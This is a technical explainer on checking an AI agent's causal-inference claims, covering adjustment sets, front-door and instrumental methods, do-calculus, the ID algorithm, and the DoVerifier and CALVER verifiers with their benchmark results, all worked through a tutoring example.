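- If Z contains a variable on a directed path, or a descendant of one, they keep only that path and its link to Z. In the simplest case Z is the middle of a chain from X to Y. The formula then returns P(y) whatever x is, although X does affect Y.
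- If Z leaves a non-causal path open, they keep that path and whatever holds its colliders open. X then has no effect on Y, but the open path makes the formula show one.

In both models, every other variable is independent of everything else. The graph allows this because an arrow permits a dependence without requiring one. A more permissive rule based on the graph alone would therefore accept sets that fail in some models.

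Adjusting for a rejected set can still give the correct estimate in a particular model. For example, adjusting for {A, M} would be harmless if practice had no effect on scores. A checker should therefore word a rejection as "the graph does not guarantee this set" and leave open whether the estimate is correct.

Agents often justify an adjustment set without mentioning paths, and may write instead that, given the parents' education, tutoring is "as good as random". Statisticians call the precise version conditional ignorability, which means that among pupils with equal Z, the hours of tutoring they took are independent of the score they would have had with x hours. Shpitser and colleagues prove that this independence holds in every model with a given graph exactly when the adjustment formula holds in every such model. A checker can therefore translate the agent's sentence into a claim about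 Z and run the same program. The claim is false for {A, M}. Among pupils with equal practice, those with fewer hours of tutoring practised more than their hours would predict, and this extra diligence would raise their scores at any number of hours.

Some set passes the backdoor criterion exactly when some set passes the adjustment criterion. Shpitser and colleagues show that removing all descendants of X from a valid set leaves a set that passes the backdoor criterion. An invalid set can also become valid this way. For example, {A, M} is invalid, but removing practice (M) leaves the valid set {A}. A checker can use the adjustment criterion to judge the set the agent named, and offer the reduced set as a correction if it passes.

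### How far a machine has checked the formula

Artemova used Rocq, the proof checker that Zhang and colleagues used for d-separation, to verify parts of the adjustment formula. She completed the proof for four small graphs: one with only the treatment and outcome, and three that add a mediator, a common cause, or a collider. She wrote each variable as an unspecified function of its parents and its own noise, so the proofs cover every choice of functions on these graphs. She also defined a second version of the outcome in which a constant replaces the treatment.

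For graphs in general she takes a detour. She first derives the formula for one particular adjustment set, the parents of X, and then splits each group further by the values of Z. Two independences turn the result into the formula for Z:

- X is independent of Z given the parents of X;
- Y is independent of the parents of X given X and Z.

In the tutoring example, the parents of X are A and U1, and both conditions hold for {A}. The second condition fails for {A, C}, because among pupils with equal hours, education and contacts, parental anxiety predicts curiosity and hence scores. The first condition fails for {A, M}, because practice depends on hours even when A and U1 are held fixed. The first condition also fails for {A, D}, although that set is valid, so this approach cannot extend the proof beyond sets that meet the backdoor criterion.

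Artemova's general theorem assumes the two independences instead of deriving them from the backdoor criterion. She argues by hand that they follow from it, but this argument has not been checked in Rocq. The argument also relies on the theorem that d-separation implies independence in probability, which Zhang and colleagues don't prove because their definition of separation involves no probabilities. The general theorem also assumes positivity and an equation that links the distributions before and after the intervention. Artemova derives the equation by hand and expects it to be easy to formalise. All variables must have finitely many values, so the theorem doesn't cover the normally distributed ones in the tutoring example.

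Textbook statements of the formula tend to leave the positivity condition implicit. Artemova added it only after the proof in Rocq turned out to need it, even for the graph with only a treatment and an outcome.

Numerical tests are a useful supplement to an incomplete proof. Vaidya and colleagues compared their adjustment routine with the intervention itself in 104 cases small enough to enumerate. The largest difference was below 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

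### Many valid sets

If somebody had also measured anxiety (U1) and curiosity (U2), the agent could choose among the 64 subsets of A, C, U1, U2, M and D. Seven pass the backdoor test. Each contains A, none contains M or D, and any that contains C also contains U1 or U2, because either of them closes the path that C opens. Fourteen subsets satisfy the adjustment criterion, since fees can be added to any of the seven. Without the descendant rule, 28 subsets pass the separation test, but half of them are wrong.

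The number of valid adjustment sets grows quickly with the size of the graph. Each additional variable that influences only the outcome doubles the number, because any valid set stays valid with or without it. With unlimited data, all valid sets give the same effect. A grader that compares the agent's set with a single reference answer will mark other correct sets wrong, and a vote among several answers may split between correct sets.

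Van der Zander, Liśkiewicz and Textor give algorithms that list all valid sets without trying every subset. The algorithms include or exclude one variable at a time, and after each decision they test whether any valid set is still possible. They need to test only one candidate set, because if it fails, every other candidate fails too. This set consists of the variables already chosen and all still-permitted variables that are ancestors of X, Y or a chosen variable.

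In the tutoring graph, the program might first leave out A. The candidate {U1, U2} leaves X ← A → Y open, so the program immediately skips every set without A. Later it might include A and C and leave out U1 and U2. The candidate {A, C} fails, so the program ends that branch too. The full list of valid sets may still be exponentially long, but the program never searches for long between one and the next.

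A shorter list contains only the minimal sets, which stop being valid if any variable is removed. Here {A} is the only minimal set, but a graph with ten separate backdoor paths, each with two variables that could block it, has 1,024.

### Choosing by precision

Valid sets agree only when data are unlimited. In a finite sample, some give much more precise estimates than others. For a linear regression on n pupils, the variance of the estimated effect is approximately

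```
variance of Y given X and Z
---------------------------
 n × variance of X given Z
```

A good set therefore explains much of the variation in scores and little of the variation in hours. For 1,000 pupils, the equations give these standard errors:

| Valid set | Standard error |
|---|---|
| {A, U2} | 0.025 |
| {A, C, U2} | 0.029 |
| {A} | 0.034 |
| {A, U1, U2} | 0.035 |
| {A, C, U1, U2} | 0.035 |
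| {A, C, U1} | 0.042 |
| {A, U1} | 0.047 |
| {A, D} | 0.058 |

Adjusting for curiosity (U2) improves precision because curiosity explains scores and is unrelated to hours. Anxiety (U1) reduces precision because it explains hours but not scores. Fees are the worst addition, because pupils who pay equal fees have nearly equal hours, which leaves little variation for estimating the effect. Adjusting for {A, D} takes three times as many pupils as adjusting for {A} to reach the same precision. The set {A, D} is valid even though it fails the backdoor test, but an analyst who rejects it for that reason loses nothing in this case.

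*Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment in causal linear models* (Henckel, Perković and Maathuis, 2022) shows how to read the best set off the graph. The set contains the parents of all variables on the directed paths from X to Y except X itself, after removing X and everything that the adjustment criterion forbids. In the example, the parents of M and Y are X, M, A and U2, and removing X and M leaves {A, U2}. No other valid set gives a smaller variance in large samples, whatever the coefficients are. *Efficient adjustment sets for population average causal treatment effect estimation in graphical models* (Rotnitzky and Smucler, 2020) extends the result to models that do not assume linear equations.

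Both results are most useful when all relevant variables have been measured. If some are missing, there may be no single best set, because the ranking can depend on coefficients that the graph does not contain. The actual tutoring data lack U1 and U2, so only {A} and {A, D} are valid, and {A} is the better choice.

### When no set works

An agent that has had several sets rejected can check whether any valid set exists instead of continuing to propose new ones. It needs to test only one set: all measured ancestors of X or Y, except X, Y and the variables on directed paths between them. Shpitser and colleagues prove that this set is valid if any set is, so if it fails, the agent can stop searching.

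For the tutoring graph, the rule gives {A}. It leaves out contacts, which come before tutoring but influence neither hours nor scores. Following the popular advice to adjust for everything measured before the treatment would mean including contacts, which would lead to the agent's estimate of 0.8.

If parental anxiety also affects exam scores directly, for instance because anxious parents make their children nervous, the graph gains an arrow from U1 to Y. No measured variable can block the resulting path X ← U1 → Y. The rule still gives {A}, which now fails, and the checker can report that no adjustment set exists among the measured variables. An effect can sometimes be computed from observational data without adjustment, though, and Shpitser and colleagues give a graph in which no adjustment set works but another formula does.

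## Checking other routes to an effect: front-door, instruments and do-calculus

Suppose some pupils have learning difficulties (H) that the education authority never recorded. These difficulties lead parents to buy more tutoring and also lower exam scores. The path X ← H → Y is then open and no measured variable can block it, so no set of measured variables is a valid adjustment set.

The effect may still be within reach if the rest of the graph is favourable. We change the tutoring example once more, so that tutoring (X) raises scores only through practice (M). The arrow X → Y disappears, and the coefficient of practice rises from 0.5 to 1:

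```
X = A + U1 + H + noise              tutoring hours
M = X + noise                       practice completed
Y = M + A + U2 - 3H + noise         exam score
```

Contacts (C) and fees (D) keep their old equations, and H has variance 1 like the other causes. An extra hour still raises the score by one point.

A regression of scores on hours and parental education (A) now gives a slope of 0.00. Among pupils whose parents have equal education, an extra hour predicts a third of a unit more learning difficulties, which lowers the score by the same one point that the hour adds. Without adjustment the slope is 0.50, because the biases from education and learning difficulties partly cancel. Adjusting for education therefore moves the estimate further from the true effect of one point per hour, even though education is a real confounder.

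### The front-door criterion

Practice lets us estimate the effect despite the hidden cause. Learning difficulties affect practice only through hours, so regressing practice on hours gives the true slope for the first link, 1. The second link, from practice to scores, is confounded, but every backdoor path from M begins with M ← X, so holding hours fixed blocks it. Regressing scores on practice and hours gives practice a coefficient of 1. Multiplying the two slopes gives 1.00, the true effect.

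The same regression gives hours a coefficient of −0.5, which reflects only the confounding by education and learning difficulties. An agent could easily misreport it as evidence that tutoring itself does harm.

Pearl's front-door criterion states when this works. In the version that Wienöbst, van der Zander and Liśkiewicz (2022), in *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs*, use, a set Z of measured variables must meet three conditions:

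- Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y;
- no backdoor path from X to Z is open;
- X blocks every backdoor path from Z to Y.

The front-door formula then gives the effect:

```
P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x' P(y | x', z) P(x')
```

The inner sum is the adjustment formula for the effect of Z on Y, with X as the adjustment set, and x' runs over all the hours that pupils have. The outer sum weights the result by how practice is distributed among pupils with x hours. The formula also needs every combination of hours and practice to occur. If hours fully determined practice, pupils with the same hours would all practise the same amount, and the second link could not be estimated.

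A checker can reuse the separation test:

```
frontdoor_valid(G, X, Y, Z):
    if Z contains X or Y: return FALSE
    if a directed path from X to Y avoids Z: return FALSE
    G1 = G without the arrows that leave X
    if not separated({X}, Z, {}) in G1: return FALSE
    G2 = G without the arrows that leave Z
    return separated(Z, {Y}, {X}) in G2
```

As with adjustment, the program has to test the exact set that the agent named. Wienöbst and colleagues show a graph in which {A} and {A, B, C} both pass, while {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} all fail. They also give a linear-time algorithm that finds a minimal set, meaning one that fails if any one or more of its variables are removed. Small sets matter because the formula sums over every combination of values in Z.

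The front-door criterion depends heavily on the absence of certain arrows. If we restore the original score equation, in which hours and practice each have a coefficient of 0.5, and keep the hidden H, the total effect is still 1. The front-door product is now 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, because it includes only the effect that runs through practice. The program would detect the direct arrow if the agent had drawn it. An unmeasured trait such as diligence biases the product upward instead. If diligence has variance 1 and each unit of it adds one unit to both practice and scores, the product rises to 1.5.

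### Instruments and an assumption outside the graph

An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. Parental anxiety (U1) would qualify in this example if somebody measured it with a questionnaire. Anxious parents buy more tutoring, and the only other path from anxiety to scores, U1 → C ← U2 → Y, is blocked at contacts. Anxiety has a covariance of 1 with hours and 1 with scores, so dividing the second by the first gives an effect of 1, even though H is hidden and even if nobody recorded practice.

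Some instruments work only after conditioning on other variables, W. *Generalized Instrumental Variables* (2013) gives a graph test for this case and takes the ratio of the covariances that remain once W is held fixed. The program deletes the arrow X → Y and then asks two things:

- Does W separate the instrument from Y? It should.
- Does W separate the instrument from X? It should not.

If X affects Y through mediators, as it does here, the program deletes the first arrow of every directed path from X to Y. Neither the instrument nor W can include mediators or their descendants. *Graphical tools for selecting conditional instrumental sets* (2022) extends the test to several instruments at once and counts 21 valid combinations in a graph with only four candidate variables.

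A wrong choice of W can invalidate a good instrument. Holding contacts fixed opens the path through U2 and lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.5. Omitting an arrow from the graph has similar consequences. If anxious parents also make their children nervous, lowering the score by half a point per unit of anxiety, the ratio is again 0.5.

Even when the graph is right and the test passes, the ratio relies on an assumption that no causal graph expresses. *Generalized Instrumental Variables* and *Graphical tools for selecting conditional instrumental sets* both use linear models, in which an extra hour has the same effect on every pupil. Suppose half of the families buy one more hour per unit of anxiety, and their children gain two points per hour. The other half buy the same hours however anxious they are, and their children would gain nothing from an extra hour. The average effect is 1 point per hour,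 but the ratio is 2 because it reflects only the families whose anxiety changes the hours they buy.

The ratio can even have the wrong sign. If half of the families add two hours of tutoring per unit of anxiety and their children gain one point per hour, while the other half cut one hour and their children would gain four points per hour, the ratio is −2 even though every pupil benefits from tutoring. The graph is the same in all these cases, so a checker that approves an instrument should state the extra assumption in its verdict, for instance "valid relative to the graph if the effect is linear and equal for all pupils".

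### The three rules of do-calculus

Adjustment and the front-door formula are both special cases of do-calculus, a set of rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. An effect is identifiable if any two models that share the graph and the distribution of the measured variables also share the effect. To show this with do-calculus, one rewrites P(y | do(x)) until no "do" remains. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, states each rule as a separation test on an altered graph:

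```
Rule 1, drop or add an observation:
    P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)
    if X and W separate Y from Z
    after deleting the arrows into X

Rule 2, swap an intervention for an observation:
    P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)
    if X and W separate Y from Z
    after deleting the arrows into X and out of Z

Rule 3, drop or add an intervention:
    P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)
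    if X and W separate Y from Z
    after deleting the arrows into X and into every
    member of Z that is not then an ancestor of W
```

Any of the sets except Y and Z may be empty. For instance, Rule 3 confirms that P(y | do(d)) = P(y), so intervening on fees does not change the distribution of scores.

In the three-step proof of the backdoor formula, rules 3 and 2 justify the last two steps:

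```
P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))    probability
             = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z)            rule 3
             = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)                rule 2
```

Rule 3 requires X and Z to be d-separated once the arrows into X are removed. X then has only outgoing arrows, so any path from X to a non-descendant must contain a collider. Rule 2 requires Z to d-separate X from Y once the arrows out of X are removed, which is the same test as in the backdoor program. With {A, M}, the derivation fails at the second line because X → M remains after the arrows into X are removed.

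The front-door formula takes a less obvious route:

```
P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P(m | do(x))        probability
             = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P(m | x)            rule 2
             = Σ_m P(y | do(x), do(m)) P(m | x)        rule 2
             = Σ_m P(y | do(m)) P(m | x)               rule 3
             = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x' P(y | x', m) P(x')    backdoor
```

The third line adds an intervention, which temporarily makes the expression more complicated. A person or language model that only tries to remove interventions will get stuck at the second line. Tikka and Karvanen (2017) point out in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* that the rules don't specify the order in which to use them.

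### The ID algorithm and what its failure means

The ID algorithm removes the guesswork. It returns a formula whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, presents a modern version that works on the mixed graph:

1. Keep the outcome and every variable that has a directed path to it avoiding the treatment.
2. Sort the kept variables into districts. Two of them share a district if a chain of two-headed arrows within the kept set joins them.
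3. For each district, go back to the full graph and "fix" all variables outside the district, one at a time. A variable is fixable if none of its descendants is also joined to it by a chain of two-headed arrows. Fixing it deletes every arrow that points into it, including two-headed ones.
4. If this succeeds for every district, multiply the resulting terms and sum over the kept variables other than the outcome.

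In terms of probabilities, each fixing step divides the current distribution by the probability of the fixed variable given its non-descendants.

In the front-door version of the example, the algorithm keeps Y, M and A, and each forms its own district. For the district {Y}, it can't fix hours (X) first, because scores (Y) are a descendant of hours and the hidden H gives X ↔ Y. But it can fix M, which deletes X → M. The only remaining descendant of hours is then fees, so X can be fixed, and so can the other variables. The result is the front-door formula, computed among pupils with equal parental education and then averaged over parental education.

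The algorithm never has to undo a step. Fixing only deletes arrows, so a variable that is fixable now will still be fixable later.

If we put the arrow X → Y back, the algorithm fixes everything except X and then stops, because hours now lead directly to scores. The sets {Y} and {X, Y} form a structure called a hedge. *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (2018) explains its significance: whenever a graph contains a hedge for an effect, two models exist that agree on all the measured data and disagree about the effect. The tutoring example provides such a pair:

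```
Model 1:  Y = M + A + U2 - 3H + noise       noise variance 1
Model 2:  Y = M - X + 2A + 2U2 + noise      noise variance 4
```

All other equations are the same in both models. The variances and covariances of education, hours, contacts, practice, fees and scores are also the same, and since all variables are normally distributed, the two models produce identical data. The effect of tutoring is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. The graph with the direct arrow permits both models, so no formula that uses only these data and this graph can give the correct effect in both.

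"Not identifiable" therefore means that no formula exists under this graph. An agent may well misread it as meaning that tutoring has no effect. An experiment or a further assumption could still make the effect identifiable. If someone measured parental anxiety, the instrument ratio would correctly give 1 in Model 1 and 0 in Model 2. The ID algorithm would still report failure, because it doesn't assume that the equations are linear.

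Measuring more variables can also help. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) starts from the pair of graphs that the algorithm returns when it fails and looks for arrows whose mechanism, if studied in more detail, would make the effect identifiable. For example, if the direct benefit of tutoring ran entirely through exam technique, and nothing else connected technique with scores or practice, measuring technique would let {M, technique} pass the front-door test.

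Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, prove that do-calculus can derive every identifiable effect. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) proves the same for effects within subgroups and shows that an earlier published algorithm for that task was unsound. The hedge test also needed correction, because the paper that introduced it stated that an effect is identifiable only if no subset of the treatments and outcomes has a hedge. Shpitser gives a counterexample in which the joint effect of two treatments is identifiable but the effect of one of them alone is not. A checker built on the published statement would reject a correct answer in this case, but the identification algorithm itself handles it correctly.

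Completeness also depends on what data are available. The classical results assume one joint distribution of all measured variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give what is to their knowledge the first formal definition of completeness, and confirm the classical results under it. They then show that do-calculus is incomplete when the data are an arbitrary collection of partial distributions. In their example, three tables that each contain two of four variables determine the joint distribution of a further pair, but no sequence of the rules derives it. This matters for an agent that combines several files, such as tutoring records from one office and exam results from another. R-universe's *Causal Effect Identification from Multiple Incomplete Data Sources* describes a program that searches for derivations in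 such cases, but failing to find one does not prove that the effect cannot be identified.

### DoVerifier: searching for a derivation

A language model may write a causal expression that looks different from the reference answer but is equal to it under the graph. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a program built to recognise such answers. In the paper's opening example, the model writes P(F | do(C), do(A), do(B), D) and the reference answer is P(F | do(B)). The two are equal because the extra terms make no difference under that problem's graph.

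DoVerifier uses breadth-first search. It applies every permitted rule of do-calculus and probability to the model's expression, then to each result, and so on, skipping expressions it has already seen. Each rule application is permitted only if it passes a separation test in NetworkX. The search stops when it reaches the reference expression or a depth limit. If it reaches the reference expression, the sequence of rules is a proof that anyone can check.

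DoVerifier's search covers only single terms of the form P(Y | ...), without sums or products. It can confirm that P(m | do(x)) equals P(m | x), but it can't represent the backdoor or front-door formula. Because do-calculus is complete, He and colleagues infer that their system finds every true equivalence. But the completeness theorem concerns derivations that may contain sums and products, so it doesn't support that claim for a search limited to single terms.

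He and his colleagues tested the program on more than 10,000 synthetic pairs, in graphs with at most ten variables, and reported 100% precision and recall. They generated each pair by applying one to four valid rules to an expression, so all the pairs they describe are equivalent, and a program that accepted everything would get the same score. The test shows that the search finds short derivations, but the claim that it rejects wrong answers depends on the proof that each rule is sound.

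The next test used CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions about small known graphs with binary variables. Four small models answered the questions, and He and colleagues compared exact string matching, GPT-4o as a judge, and DoVerifier:

| Model | String match | GPT-4o judge | DoVerifier | DoVerifier after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
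| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

For Mistral-7B, string matching missed more than a third of all answers that DoVerifier accepted. For the last two models, the judge accepted fewer answers than string matching did, which means it rejected at least 22% of all answers even though they were identical to the reference.

DoVerifier can never give a lower score than string matching, because an identical expression needs no derivation. Most of the additional answers it accepted contained an intervention where the reference had an observation, and the two happened to be equal under the graph. In such cases, an answer would get credit even if it mistakenly treated a question about association as one about an effect.

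DoVerifier can't check one of the worked examples in the prompt. The example uses the local water company as an instrument for the effect of liking spicy food on cholera, with poverty as an unobserved confounder, and equates the effect with an instrument ratio. That ratio can't be derived from the graph by do-calculus without an extra assumption, and it can't be expressed in DoVerifier's language.

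### Do the feedback rules agree with the backdoor criterion?

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment. DoVerifier checked each expression against the model's own graph, without the reference answer, and added a diagnostic message to the prompt before the model's one retry. Accuracy rose for all four models, with the largest gain for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.73 to 0.93.

He and colleagues did not include a control in which the model tries again without a diagnosis. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the second attempt itself, and call the experiment a proof of concept. They also note that some recent frontier models already score close to the maximum on CLadder, so the gains of four small models are weak evidence of how much a current agent would benefit.

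Three rules generate most of the messages. They flag an observed variable if it is a mediator, if it is a common cause of treatment and outcome, or if it remains connected to the outcome given everything else in the expression. We can apply them to the original tutoring graph, without H, where {A} is the valid adjustment set:

| Variable held fixed | Backdoor criterion | Feedback on this variable |
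|---|---|---|
| A | needed | replace it with do(A) |
| C, in addition to A | makes the set invalid | warning of bias |
| M, in addition to A | makes the set invalid | drop it |
| D, in addition to A | rejected, though harmless | none |

The rules give the same result as the criterion for practice and contacts but not for parental education, the one variable the agent has to adjust for. Replacing A with do(A) describes an experiment that changes the parents' education, which is a different operation from adjusting for A.

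In the tutoring graph, the replacement leaves the expression's value unchanged because nothing in the graph influences A. But suppose each unit of unmeasured family wealth adds one unit to parents' education and one point to scores. {A} is still a valid adjustment set. With tutoring hours set by intervention, pupils whose parents have one more unit of education now score 1.5 points higher on average, but raising the parents' education by one unit would add only one point. An agent that followed the advice would therefore get one point when the original expression gives 1.5. The message is worded more carefully than the rule, since it suggests do(A) only if an intervention is intended.

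The rule about remaining connections would also flag A because education is associated with scores, but that association is part of what makes education a confounder. The mediator rule flags the treatment, tutoring hours, in P(y | x, a), the term from which the adjustment formula is built, because tutoring hours lie on the path A → X → Y. The model would then be advised to drop the treatment. Feedback taken directly from the backdoor test would include neither objection, because {A} passes the test.

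## Turning an agent's written reasoning into something a program can check

All the checks so far take graphs and sets of variables as input, but agents mostly write prose. If an agent reports that it "accounted for family background", no separation test can run until somebody decides whether that means parental education (A), family-teacher contacts (C) or both. A human reader can ask the agent which it meant, but a program needs a graph and a set in a format it can parse.

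Vaidya and colleagues get these through the prompt. Their checker, CALVER, lets the model reason however it likes but requires a trace with six labelled slots. Suppose the education authority supplies the tutoring graph and asks for one valid adjustment set for the effect of tutoring on exam scores. This trace passes:

```
graph        the ten arrows of the tutoring graph
query        adjustment set, treatment X, outcome Y
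strategy     backdoor set {A}
derivation   backdoor adjustment, applied to {A}
result       {A} is valid
answer       {A}
```

If the trace names {A, C} instead of {A} throughout, it fails three of the six checks:

| Slot | What the program tests | {A} | {A, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | It parses and matches the supplied graph | pass | pass |
| Query | Treatment, outcome and task match the question | pass | pass |
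| Strategy | The proposed set is valid on the graph | pass | fail |
| Derivation record | The entry has the right format and names the declared operation | pass | pass |
| Computed result | The claimed result survives recomputation | pass | fail |
| Answer | The final answer agrees with the recomputed result | pass | fail |

Each check is worth one point, so the correct trace scores 6 and the wrong one scores 3. The wrong trace gets its points for copying the graph correctly, addressing the right question and following the format.

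For a numeric question, the result slot holds an estimate, which the program recomputes using the agent's adjustment set. It accepts any value within a preset tolerance. If the authority asks whether an extra hour adds more than 0.9 points, the agent's original analysis is recorded as the adjustment set {A, C}, the estimate 0.80 and the conclusion "no". Only the strategy check fails, because the set is wrong but the estimate and conclusion both follow from it.

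The program checks only the format of the derivation record, so nonsense in a correctly formatted record doesn't lower the score. In one printed trace, the model had to separate two variables in an eight-variable graph, and its derivation consists of a single operation called "node_insertion", which is not a rule of d-separation. The answer is still correct, and the trace had the highest score of those sampled for that problem. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that the answer is correct than that the derivation is.

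The other checks do respond to content. When Vaidya and colleagues swapped the final answer in 6,983 traces that had earned full marks, every trace dropped to three points. Some of these traces cited a path as evidence, and replacing one arrow in that path lowered each of their scores by exactly one point.

### When the agent draws the graph

The question in the example above included the graph. CALVER can also score a trace on a constructed graph, which the model builds from a text, and the score then measures validity relative to that graph. For example, {A, C} earns six points out of six on the wrong graph described at the start, in which contacts are a common cause of hours and scores.

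Vaidya and colleagues prove that a constructed graph only has to give the right results on the two tests in the backdoor program, one for forbidden variables and one for separation. If two graphs give the same results on both tests for a set of variables, the program reaches the same verdict on that set, however much the graphs differ elsewhere.

This makes the F1 score, the usual measure of graph accuracy, a poor guide. It combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that the model drew. A model that reverses only the arrow from tutoring to fees has an F1 score of 0.90, and {A} is valid on its graph, as it is on the true one. A model that omits only the arrow from parental education to scores has a higher F1 score, 0.95, but its graph has no open backdoor path left. A trace that adjusts for nothing would therefore get full marks, even though it reports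 1.33 instead of 1.

### Why a majority vote fails

A language model often gives different answers to the same question. Self-consistency, a common way to use this variation, samples several traces and returns the most frequent answer. This works when correct traces agree, but many graph questions have several correct answers, and the vote counts each one separately.

Vaidya and colleagues give an example in which 60% of traces are correct but split evenly among four valid answers, so each gets 15% of the votes. The other 40% all give the same wrong answer, which wins the vote, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more likely. The wrong answer would still win if the correct traces were split between only two valid answers, with 30% each. A program that recognises any valid answer needs just one correct trace, and the chance that eight samples include at least one is above 99.9%.

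They also prove that in such cases the probability of a correct vote has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of samples. This explains why a correct vote becomes unlikely with many samples, but the bound is too loose to predict what happens with eight, since in the example it stays above 1 until there are 45.

This pattern occurs in real samples. One question asked for a set that separates Q from O in a graph where both point to G. Three traces each gave a different valid set, but two gave {G}, so {G} won the vote. That answer is invalid because G is a collider, and it is the only variable that opens the path when conditioned on. Among 576 groups of traces that contained at least one valid answer, an invalid answer was the sole winner in 226, or 39%.

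CALVER returns the earliest trace with the highest score. It found a valid answer in 68.6% of those 226 groups. Across all 576 it corrected 197 wrong votes, but it also replaced 54 correct votes with wrong answers. The scoring rule probably explains many of these errors. Because all six points have equal weight, a well-formatted wrong trace can outscore a badly formatted correct one. In the example with Q and O, one of the valid traces scored 1 and an invalid trace scored 4. It would be safer to accept only traces that pass the strategy check, and to report failure if none does.

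### Results on supplied graphs

The main test used CLEAR, a 2024 benchmark of questions about causal graphs. Vaidya and colleagues selected 126 questions that have several valid answers and sampled eight traces per question from small open models. Each method then had to pick one trace from the same eight:

| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| CALVER's format checks without the validity check | 23.5% |
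| First trace | 24.8% |
| Language model as judge | 27.4% |
| The model's own confidence | 30.1% |
| Reward model, trained on human preferences | 30.5% |
| Majority vote | 30.9% |
| CALVER | 42.1% |
| Ceiling: at least one trace is correct | 51.8% |

The best generic scorer, at 30.5%, did no better than a vote. Rewarding good format alone (first row) did slightly worse than taking the first trace, so CALVER's advantage comes from the graph test.

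A larger judge model also fell well short of the ceiling. On a harder set of 498 questions, a judge with 72 billion parameters saw the same graph as the checker and picked a correct trace 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a vote and a ceiling of 23.1%. It wrote substantive critiques that named missed backdoor paths, but its scores did not distinguish valid traces from invalid ones. A judge with 12 billion parameters gave its top mark to 78% of all traces. Both judges date from 2024, and a current frontier model might do much better.

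Training a model to imitate the checker did not work either. On a separate set of numeric questions, a small model trained to predict CALVER's scores picked correct traces 77.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% for a vote and 79.9% for CALVER itself. The small model's predictions were off by about 0.8 points on the six-point scale. Errors of this size can change the order of the top few scores, which determines which trace is chosen.

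More samples help a checker more than they help a vote. For a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the results on CLEAR were:

| Traces sampled | Vote | CALVER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 29.9% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 38.1% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 44.7% |
| 16 | 32.5% | 51.6% |
| 32 | 32.5% | 57.9% |

The gain depends on how many valid answers a question has. With eight traces, CALVER raised the same model's accuracy from 44.4% to 75.6% on d-separation questions and from 25.0% to 38.9% on backdoor questions. On questions that ask for a cycle in a graph, it added less than two points. On yes/no questions, correct traces all give the same answer, so they don't split the vote. The checker and the vote scored within two points of each other on two yes/no benchmarks.

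Vaidya and colleagues tested how much the graph matters by damaging the checker's copy and leaving the traces unchanged. The gain over voting was 14.7 points with the intact graph, 13.7 with a tenth of the arrows deleted, 11.5 with a tenth reversed, 10.4 with a quarter altered in mixed ways, and 6.6 with a completely corrupted graph. Mild damage reduces the gain only slightly because many of the damaged arrows are irrelevant to the question.

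The percentages on CLEAR need a qualification because the grader applied the same graph test as the checker. A program that ignored the format and tested only the final answers would therefore have reached the 51.8% ceiling automatically. CALVER shows that validity is a better signal than popularity when the graph is supplied, but an analyst who has the graph should run an algorithm that computes a valid set directly from it, which requires no traces.

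Two other experiments avoid the shared test. In one, the do-calculus prover DoVerifier replaced CALVER and accepted the earliest trace whose own expression it could prove. On 240 identification problems, accuracy rose from 49.6% for the first trace to 80.0%. The other used numeric questions with known exact effects.

### Wrong answers with full marks

The numeric questions asked whether an effect was greater than zero. Of 2,376 traces, 585 got full marks, and 51 of these gave the wrong answer. Six included the treatment in its own adjustment set, as described earlier. In the other 45, the effect was so close to zero that the tolerance covered both answers.

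This second kind of error can also occur in the tutoring example. Suppose the authority asks whether an extra hour adds more than 0.99 points, and the checker accepts estimates within 0.02 of its own. The agent adjusts for {A}, makes a small arithmetic slip, reports 0.985 instead of 1.00, and answers "no". Its trace passes all six checks, although the correct answer is "yes".

Vaidya and colleagues therefore define a strict certificate with two further conditions:

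- the adjustment set passes the full backdoor test, including its ban on the treatment and the treatment's descendants;
- the recomputed effect differs from the threshold by more than the tolerance.

All 51 wrong traces fail at least one of these conditions, but the conditions also leave the certificate unable to settle close cases. Only 45% of the traces with a correct answer got full marks, since the rest had a missing or faulty slot. A supervisor who treated every failed check as an error would therefore reject more than half of the correct answers in this experiment.

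### Reading the graph from a text

Agents often start from documents, so Vaidya and colleagues also turned published networks into prose. In one cell-signalling problem, the protein PKC affects the proteins PKA and Raf, and PKA affects Raf. The model must find an adjustment set for the effect of PKA on Raf, and the answer is {PKC}. The simplest version of the text lists the three arrows in words, a harder one describes the mechanism, and the hardest is a narrative. The checker used only the graph that the model constructed in each trace, while the grader used the original graph.

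| Text | Graph exactly right | Vote | CALVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| States each arrow | 83% | 50.8% | 75.0% |
| Describes mechanisms | 37% | 31.3% | 45.5% |
| Narrative | 34% | 33.3% | 50.9% |

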